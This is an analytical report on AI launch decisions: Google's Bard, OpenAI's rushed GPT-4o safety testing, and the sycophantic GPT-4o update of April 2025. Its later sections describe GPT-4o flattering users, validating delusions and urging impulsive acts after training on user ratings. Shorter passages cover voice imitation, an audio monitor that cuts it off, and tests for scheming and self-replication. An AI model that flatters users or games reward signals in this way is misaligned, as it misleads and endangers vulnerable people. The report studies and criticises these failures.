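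Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and asked employees to test it before the launch. Screenshots of their discussion show that one employee called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One employee reported that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would end in a crash, and another got answers about scuba diving that could have killed someone. In February an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

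The screenshots are good evidence of what employees thought, but they don't show how often Bard failed, because people are more likely to post an answer with fatal diving advice than a correct one. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google had tested its new products enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Most of the people who tried Bard were presumably not safety staff, so their complaints were closer to customer feedback than to a formal review.

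In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted their assessment of Bard's risks. According to two unnamed people familiar with the process, the reviewers thought Bard was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking the launch. The same people said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down how severe the risks were.

Gennai disputes part of this. She told The New York Times by email that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She also said the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, and that they approved a limited launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

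Both sides agree that she changed the document. Her statement that the reviewers should not recommend for or against the launch makes it more plausible that they had done so and that she removed the recommendation. The two sides disagree about whether her changes made the risks look smaller or larger. Settling that would require comparing the two versions, which neither news report published.

If the unnamed sources are right, the senior leaders received a list of Bard's risks but not the reviewers' conclusion that those risks should stop the launch. That would have let them decide that the benefits outweighed the risks without overruling their own reviewers and leaving a record of it. They may still have known about the opposition, given how many employees had read the February message.

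### Did the objections change Bard?

Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023 to people in the United States and the United Kingdom who applied for access (Fortune, 2023). Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called it "an early experiment". Google limited the length of conversations to keep them on topic, according to its *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress*. The launch was therefore restricted and had safeguards, but the reviewers had wanted no launch at all.

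Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. The timing gives this some support, because in February the company had spoken of releasing Bard widely within weeks. But Bloomberg's sources said that executives had decided in December to call Bard an "experiment", expecting the public to forgive faults in a product with that label. If so, they chose the label about three months before the reviewers' assessment. Google could also have wanted a small launch to protect its search business, which a misbehaving chatbot could have hurt.

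Google's reviewers could apparently change how Bard spoke, but not decide whether it launched. According to a Google report cited by Dave, Gennai's team prompted the decision to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat it as human. This is the company's own account, but unlike Google's general references to debate, it identifies a specific safeguard and the people who prompted it.

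### What changed between the two decisions

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the difference. Google said in early 2023 that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Microsoft's ethicists and other employees had warned in writing about a planned chatbot, but the company still launched one in its Bing search engine about six weeks before Bard reached the public. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about problems that could be fixed later. Because the two companies had separate review procedures and both launched over objections within two months, the pressure they shared is a better explanation than flaws in either procedure.

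The US Justice Department made a similar argument in its antitrust case over Google's dominance. It argued that Google had hesitated over the technology until Microsoft's plans with OpenAI became public, as Fortune (2023) reported from the trial that October. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive who oversaw search, testified that Google had been keeping its technology "behind the covers" while gradually developing it. His testimony confirms that Google held back, but it doesn't establish why. The product may have been unfinished, or Google may have held it back for safety reasons. Both sides were also trying to win the case. The government wanted to show that Google moved only when a rival forced it to, and Google had reason to play down its strength.

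The technology had also improved. Google said LaMDA, on which Bard was partly based, had become safer and more accurate over the years. This may partly explain why executives became more willing to release a chatbot, but it can't explain much of the change between autumn 2022, when Google allowed only the narrow demos in AI Test Kitchen, and March 2023, when it released Bard.

Executives made the final decision both times. In 2020 they were cautious themselves, and the safety principles supported holding Meena back, so nobody found out whether reviewers could stop a launch that the leadership wanted. In 2023 the leadership wanted to launch Bard and did so over the reviewers' objections. The reviewers may have seemed powerful in 2020 only because executives agreed with them, so the Meena decision doesn't show that they once had power and later lost it.

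Google did change how it treated experiments. Meena's developers had asked for a limited release, and Google had refused because the chatbot did not meet its standards. In 2023, reviewers could not recommend against Bard's release because it was limited. There is a reasonable case for the second approach, since a small launch exposes fewer people, can reveal faults that testers missed, and is easy to reverse. But someone who follows bad diving advice is in as much danger from an experiment as from a finished product. Calling a launch an experiment also makes most sense when the company has not already decided to use the technology more widely, and Google said at the time that it would soon put generative AI into its search engine.

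Google split up the Responsible Innovation team in January 2024, the month Gennai left as its head. A spokesman told Dave that 90% of the staff had moved to the trust and safety division, and that the change would strengthen their work. Some of the unnamed sources said the company had not told them how the reviews would continue. By then, a council inside Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's most advanced models, was responsible for reviewing them.

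## GPT-4o in May 2024: safety tests in one week

The OpenAI staff who tested GPT-4o complained that the company had fixed the launch date in advance and left them about a week to finish the tests. They expected the model to pass, unlike Google's reviewers, who had thought Bard too risky to release the year before.

GPT-4o handles text, sound and images in a single model. It matched the older GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and developers paid half as much to use it. It was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its five-month-old Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, staff scored a model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, meaning the ability to act without human help. The highest of the four scores became the overall score, and OpenAI could launch a model only if that score was medium or low.

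### From the first tests to the launch

The fullest account is a Washington Post investigation from July 2024, which the Sun Journal republished. The Post spoke to three unnamed people who knew about the tests and to an unnamed representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for them. The dates of the outside testing come from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

| When (2024) | What happened |
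|---|---|
| Early March | Outside experts start red-teaming early versions of the model |
| April | The preparedness team's representative talks to OpenAI's leaders about the tight schedule, and they agree on a fallback plan |
| A few weeks before launch | The team rehearses the tests and warns the Safety Advisory Group that it will have little time to study the results |
| Before the final tests begin | OpenAI invites employees to a launch party |
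| A single week before launch | Staff run the tests, despite complaints from employees |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| 21 May | OpenAI promises additional time for safety testing before major launches |
| Late June | Outside experts finish red-teaming the voice feature |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |

Under the fallback plan, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This gave the testers some influence over what the public would get, and it meant that OpenAI could probably keep its launch date whatever they found. Still, the company treated the tests as more than a formality. According to the representative, it spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model was available.

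The party became the best-known detail of the episode. One of the unnamed people complained that OpenAI had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The invitations suggest that OpenAI's leaders did not expect the tests to change the launch date, but the testers also expected the model to pass. The invitations are weaker evidence that OpenAI would have launched whatever the results, because it could have cancelled the party.

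OpenAI probably chose 13 May for the launch because of Google. In *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), anonymous current and former employees said OpenAI knew that Google would present new AI features at its annual conference on 14 May and wanted to draw attention away from them. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates.

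The denial is hard to believe in full. Fortune (2024) described the launch as "preemptive" that same week, two months before the Washington Post's report. The preparedness team's representative also conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". If readiness alone had set the date, OpenAI could have moved it instead of squeezing the timing.

According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, for more time before the launch. She replied that the date could not change. The objection had reached an executive who could probably have influenced the date, but the launch of the text model went ahead unchanged.

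The same source said that Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams needed more time, even when OpenAI's commercial teams objected. If that's true, the public never heard which launches were delayed. It would also make the refusal in May more significant, because Murati had apparently been willing to agree to such requests when the date mattered less.

Two named former employees have criticised OpenAI in similar terms. William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates. He had resigned in February 2024, so he could not have seen the GPT-4o tests. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned within days of the launch, but his public criticism was of the company's priorities in general.

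### What the week covered

GPT-4o had more than a week of safety testing. The week covered only the final tests under the Preparedness Framework, while GPT-4's six months covered all the safety work after training, including work to improve the model's behavior. Outside experts had been red-teaming GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before the launch, and OpenAI said in its safety update of 21 May that more than 70 had taken part. A fairer comparison is six months against at least ten weeks, which is still a large drop.

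The early testing could not replace the final week's tests, because training can change what a model can do. Staff had to wait for the version OpenAI planned to launch, and they received it late. The Washington Post's sources said they then had a week, while one of Kahn and colleagues' sources said they had nine days, with some people working more than 20 hours a day.

The published results support the staff's expectation that GPT-4o would pass. OpenAI gave it a low score in three of the four areas:

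- *Cybersecurity.* Staff set the model 172 hacking challenges and gave it ten attempts at each. It solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level.
- *Biological weapons.* Experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat. OpenAI assigned them at random to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a special version of GPT-4o that it had trained not to refuse. It concluded that the model did not help enough to reach the medium level.
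- *Autonomy.* Staff gave the model tasks that it would need to complete in order to copy itself and acquire resources without help. It managed some of the steps but failed the whole task in all 100 trials.

Two outside organisations also tested GPT-4o, but only after OpenAI had released it, which was too late to affect the launch. Their findings were reassuring. METR gave the model 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thought it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of "catastrophic scheming". With GPT-4, by contrast, an outside group had tested earlier versions before the launch.

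OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The preparedness team's representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do it and the team was rethinking its whole approach. Because he was defending the tests, his concession is better evidence of time pressure than the anonymous complaints.

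Both sides may be right, because staff can complete every test on a list in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result or repeat a test that may have gone wrong. That matters little unless the model behaves in ways its testers didn't expect. The Safety Advisory Group was also short of time and had to advise on the launch after only a brief look at the results.

### The dispute over persuasion

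One GPT-4o result came into question after the launch. In late September 2024, in an article on OpenAI's internal conflicts, the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had worked very long hours and reached their first verdict on incomplete data. A later analysis put the model's persuasiveness above the company's internal limit. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* summarised the article.

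Kahn and colleagues published a similar account days later and wrote that several sources had independently confirmed parts of it. One of these sources said that OpenAI had not finished or verified all its tests by the launch, although the safety team had preliminarily assessed GPT-4o as safe. Later, a safety researcher told coworkers that the model might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion. A high rating would have barred the launch until safeguards lowered the rating.

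OpenAI had published a lower rating in the system card that August. It measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's opinions on political topics, then compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. Overall, the AI was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI described this result as only just crossing from low into medium.

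OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice separately, on more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. An audio clip from GPT-4o shifted their opinions 78% as much as a clip from a human, and a conversation with the model shifted them 65% as much as a conversation with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk for persuasion.

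OpenAI doesn't dispute that a researcher found higher risk ratings after the launch, but it told Kahn and colleagues that a flaw in the method had caused them and that they did not reflect the model's real risk. OpenAI has described the flaw only in general terms, and outsiders would need to see the researcher's analysis to judge whether the test was sound.

GPT-4o's published score was near the bottom of the medium range, so a high rating would have required a much larger effect than the one OpenAI reported. A difference that large between two tests of the same model suggests that at least one was badly wrong. It doesn't show which one, and staff had done the first in a hurry.

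OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. This is a poor answer to the worry about persuasion. If a chatbot nudged many users towards a political opinion, few would notice, and nobody would report it as an accident.

More time before the launch might not have changed the rating, but it would probably have let OpenAI debate it before the public got the model. If the researcher's result had arrived in early May, the company would have had to find the flaw, use its fallback version or postpone. The result instead arrived when GPT-4o was already in use, and OpenAI had a strong reason to prefer the lower score.

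A similar finding today would not block a launch under the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release. That month OpenAI also released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

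### The voice feature

Murati demonstrated GPT-4o's voice feature during the live launch on 13 May, but the public initially got a model that answered only in text. OpenAI postponed the voice feature in June, citing safety among its reasons. By July it had moved the release to the autumn because safety tests were continuing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week*. The Decoder also wrote that confusing announcements had led many users to expect the voice feature on launch day, so it is hard to say how long the delay was.

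Outside testers found problems that a text model could not have had. In rare cases, GPT-4o began to imitate the voice of the person talking to it. In one recording, it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice much like the tester's. In response, OpenAI limited the model to a few preset voices made with voice actors. It also built a separate program that monitors the audio output and cuts it off if the voice changes. In the company's own tests, this program caught every meaningful change of voice, but it also sometimes ended harmless conversations.

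OpenAI made other changes too. It blocked erotic and violent speech, and told the model not to sing during the first limited trial so that it would not reproduce copyrighted songs. Its system card compares an early version of the model with the one it released:

| Behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person by voice when it should | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies the speaker of a famous quotation when it should | 70% | 83% |
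| Responds properly to questions about a speaker's personal traits | 60% | 84% |

These scores are better evidence of improvement than the hand-picked answers OpenAI published for GPT-4, because they cover whole sets of test questions. But OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came after May, so the scores don't show what the extra weeks contributed.

The testers also showed signs of becoming attached to the voice. According to an article republished by the MIT Media Lab, they thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. This prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional wellbeing, for which researchers surveyed more than 4,000 people that autumn. In the system card, OpenAI called such remarks apparently benign but worth investigating over a longer period. There is no sign that the testers' reactions changed the release.

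Held defended the company by telling the Washington Post that OpenAI had initially withheld some multimedia features "to continue our safety work". The new safeguards support her claim that safety work continued, but safety may not have been the only reason for the wait. GPT-4o can answer speech in about a third of a second on average, and OpenAI may have needed more computing power to do that for millions of people.

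A delay also did OpenAI less harm once it had demonstrated the voice feature. The demonstration had already drawn attention away from Google, and anyone who wanted to try GPT-4o could use the text model. No public account identifies an employee who asked for the postponement. If somebody did, they asked at a much easier time than the colleagues who had wanted to move the launch itself.

### Whether later models got more time

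OpenAI promised additional time in May 2024, and Held repeated the commitment in July. Its next major model, o1, which was better at reasoning and mathematics, came out on 12 September. A source told Kahn and colleagues that some employees thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. The source said many of the teams under Murati objected to the launch, but the company overruled them because Altman wanted to impress investors. OpenAI was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion.

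This evidence is thin because it depends mainly on one anonymous source, who mixed complaints about safety with complaints about an unfinished product. The source also said that the team that makes a model more helpful and safer after its main training was still working on o1 weeks after the launch, which outsiders could not have known. OpenAI normally finished this step before launch. But it had released only a less capable "preview" and a smaller version, so continued work on the full model did not necessarily mean that the launch was rushed.

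OpenAI answered questions about o1 with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board's safety committee. They said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safeguards. A named statement carries more weight than an anonymous one, but Kolter and Nakasone were defending a process they oversaw.

The next report about OpenAI's schedule was the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025). Eight people familiar with the work said they had recently been given just days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) explains that they included employees and outside testers, and that they said they would normally have had several months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*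 identifies the model they were then testing as o3, o1's successor.

These people also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. One recalled that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, Windows Central reported. A few days of testing would miss capabilities that take that long to find. But GPT-4 was new to its testers, and once they know about a dangerous ability, they can check the next model for it quickly.

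OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the reduction, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But automated tests only find what they were designed to find, and red teamers need enough time to try things. Cutting that time is therefore most serious when a model can do something earlier ones could not.

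Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published the new version of its Preparedness Framework and said that it might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune. In 2024, a competitor's conference had apparently already determined how long OpenAI's staff could test.

Comparable figures for models after o3 are hard to find, so it isn't clear whether test periods have kept shrinking. OpenAI has since postponed launches to do more safety work. It delayed its open-weight model by about three weeks in July 2025, and in August 2026 it said it was delaying Astra because hackers might use it to outmatch defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In both cases the company had a specific danger in mind, whereas GPT-4o's testers had only wanted more time to look for dangers.

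Such requests may have become more successful since the board's safety committee gained the power to delay releases, four months after the GPT-4o launch. Kolter testified about delays the committee caused but didn't say how much extra time the testers got.

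## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against user ratings

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Before the release, some of the company's testers had felt that something was wrong with the new version. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a trial had liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. OpenAI itself disclosed the testers' doubts, whereas the evidence that staff had objected to GPT-4o's original launch a year earlier came mainly from unnamed sources.

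AI researchers call the fault *sycophancy*, which means pleasing or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### Four checks, one of which could block a launch

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Each new version went through four kinds of check.

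| Check | What it involved | Could it block a launch? | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | OpenAI mentions no such power | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | OpenAI mentions no such power | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
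| Safety evaluations | Tests of direct harm, mostly by malicious users, and of answers about suicide and health | Yes | No separate result published |
| A/B tests | A small share of users tried the new version | OpenAI mentions no such power | Users liked it |

The tests that could block a launch were poorly suited to catching sycophancy. A model can refuse to help someone build a weapon and still tell a user in the middle of a delusion that he is right. OpenAI also had tests for false claims and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress. It reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, so an update it considered "fairly subtle" may not have been red teamed.

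OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though avoiding sycophancy was part of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching whether users came to rely on ChatGPT emotionally, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

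### How user ratings changed the training

To update GPT-4o, staff first train a model on examples of good answers and then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure correctness and another safety. Staff give each signal a weight, and the weights determine which answers score highest.

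The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

In an invented example, someone asks ChatGPT about a bad business plan, and the model writes two answers. The candid one scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings. The flattering one scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on user ratings. Each answer's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight.

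| Weight of main signal | Weight of ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The candid answer scores much higher on the main signal alone and still scores higher when ratings have a weight of 0.2. The flattering answer scores higher once that weight passes two-sevenths, or about 0.29. At 0.3 the gap is only 0.01, but training repeats the comparison over a great many answers and pushes the model toward flattery each time.

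The example also shows how changes that look harmless on their own can do damage together. Suppose one team gives ratings a weight of 0.2 and another team's change adds 0.1. The candid answer wins when each team tests only its own change, but it can lose when the two are combined. OpenAI described a similar problem with changes of different kinds. The update also altered how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and each may have contributed to the sycophancy.

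OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account has no comparison with the same update trained without the ratings. The ratings are still the best-supported cause. The teams that examined the update afterwards reached the same conclusion, according to a November 2025 New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times.

### What the testers said, and why OpenAI launched anyway

According to OpenAI, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. It doesn't say that any tester called the model dangerous or asked the company to stop the launch.

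The New York Times reported a sharper warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and the one that did best in A/B tests, which staff called HH, then went to Model Behavior. A member of the team said that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

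The two accounts conflict on whether anyone had named the problem, though both could be true if staff named it on Slack but not in their test reports. The article places the Slack channel before the launch decision but doesn't give its date or say whether the people who decided had read it. Dated messages from the channel would settle most of these questions. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, answered questions on Reddit hours after the rollback. VentureBeat (2025) reported that she acknowledged it was a mistake to give too much weight to short-term feedback, but its summary mentions no warning from her team.

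Even the weaker version shows that OpenAI overruled its testers. The company wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The people who made the decision therefore knew of the objection beforehand, and they launched the update unchanged. The admission is strong evidence because it hurts OpenAI.

OpenAI said it released the update because users who had tried the new version responded positively. Four employees told the Times that those users had also been more likely to come back every day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Under him, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had by then become an important measure at OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor the Times names the person who made the final decision to release the update.

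People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it makes them feel brilliant, and a return rate doesn't show which. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that people come back when ChatGPT is useful enough. That is often true, but a rise in return rates was poor evidence against testers who thought the model was trying too hard to keep people talking, because the flattery they objected to may have caused the rise.

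OpenAI's decision to launch the update despite testers' doubts was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. Testers who spend hours with every new version will often find something slightly off, and OpenAI hasn't published how often they had raised such doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about most updates, a rule that any doubt stops a launch would have stopped most launches.

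OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a week to test what worried the testers, without abandoning the update. It hadn't announced the update in advance, so a short delay would have disappointed nobody outside the company. A rough test for sycophancy didn't need months of work, since an independent developer, Tim Duffy, had one available by the time VentureBeat covered the rollback. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviewed OpenAI's account on his blog, thought the "biggest miss" was going with the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

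### From release to rollback

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases the previous version, which staff call GG |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release HH |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and Altman says it has "improved both intelligence and personality" |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users complain, and by Sunday OpenAI decides to withdraw HH |
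| Late Sunday | OpenAI changes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | All users have the older version, and OpenAI publishes a first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

The complaints were specific and easy to check. In one widely shared post, a user jokingly proposed selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the plan genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the chatbot praised his clarity and self-trust. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, warned that training models to please people was dangerous.

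Public complaints probably persuaded OpenAI to roll back the update, after the testers' doubts had failed to stop its launch. The complaints weren't OpenAI's only source of information, as it wrote that it had monitored usage and "internal signals, including user feedback" over the weekend. But its metrics had favoured the update, and two days of normal use were unlikely to have reversed them. Users reported much the same fault as the testers, but they did so publicly, to an audience of millions, with screenshots that anyone could understand. The complaints may have moved OpenAI as much through embarrassment as through concern for users.

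GG's history supports this explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quoted Altman as saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to the Times, those updates included GG. GG had caused no comparable outcry, and OpenAI had left it in place for about a month. The company then returned everyone to GG, because going further back would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI publicly described GG as having "more balanced" behaviour.

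Users' complaints are a poor substitute for a check before launch because they reveal only obvious flattery. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, said at the time that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and that he expected later models to be harder to catch. The people most at risk may also be the least likely to complain. In March 2025 Altman and other executives received emails from delighted users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked his staff to look into the messages, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this was how the company first noticed the new behaviour.

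User complaints can also bring back a flattering model. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, citing declining use. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Decoder, reported that OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

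### What is known about harm to users

The update was live for only a few days, and the best-known lawsuits over GPT-4o concern other periods. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025) reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. According to Fortune, his parents blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and its tendency towards sycophancy. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes a conversation from 28 March in which, it alleges, the chatbot answered another user's plea for help in the role of God. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August, more than three months after the rollback. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions.

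If these allegations are true, the rollback did not remove the danger, because versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept in use also had the fault. The suits would then bear more on the company's wider choices in designing the model than on the April decision.

Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early even though staff had warned that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative, Fortune reported. OpenAI's own account of the April update partly supports this, since testers did have doubts. For the original launch in May 2024, the public evidence is that staff wanted more time for tests, which is a different complaint. The plaintiffs would need internal documents to show that anyone had warned of sycophancy that early.

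OpenAI denies responsibility. In the Raine case, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of service and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, according to *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* by Orlins, a public defender who strongly supports the family. The company has also described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service". If judges accept this, the plaintiffs could lose much of their case, because product liability law traditionally applies to products, not services, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains.

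The courts have not settled whether OpenAI is liable, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated the question as open on 1 December 2026. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of the cases in early 2026, and by June the number had reached at least 18, according to lawyers cited in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. A federal judge let the Soelberg estate's suit continue in April 2026, but he decided only that it could run alongside a separate suit over the mother's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

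In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The subpoena does not establish wrongdoing, but it could uncover messages showing what the testers told their managers. Eight states sued the company in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

Evidence from outside the courts shows that people came to harm while using ChatGPT, but not how often ChatGPT was the cause. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill without a chatbot. Some users also say GPT-4o helped them, including one man who told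 the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide.

OpenAI's safety researchers had some evidence about heavy use before the April update. As part of the wellbeing study that GPT-4o's voice feature had prompted, they and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The results, published in March 2025, showed that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may simply talk to chatbots more. The researchers suggested encouraging users to take a break during very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea "fell by the wayside", according to the Times article republished by the MIT Media Lab, and OpenAI took it up only months later,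 after reports of severe effects on users.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to change how it approved updates:

- It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would give spot checks more weight in the final decision.
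- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI's first promise matters most, because it would have let the testers' doubts stop the April update. It is also the hardest to check from outside, since the public may never learn that OpenAI blocked a launch, whereas new tests appear in system cards.

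OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives scores on which lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scoring method produced the published results, the improvement may partly reflect the model learning to produce answers that score well.

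Other behaviour tests were not ready when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI said in August that its evaluations of emotional dependency still needed work. Its October *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two new tests, which the company ran on the August version after its release. On the test for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, the August version gave acceptable answers 51% of the time, compared with 98% for a version released on 3 October. On the test covering conversations with users who showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the scores were 27% and 93%.

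OpenAI built the tests from conversations that its models had handled badly, so the results don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. They do show how much a launch review can miss without the right test. But blocking GPT-5 might not have helped, because users would have stayed on GPT-4o. A team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, compared the two models in October and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems.

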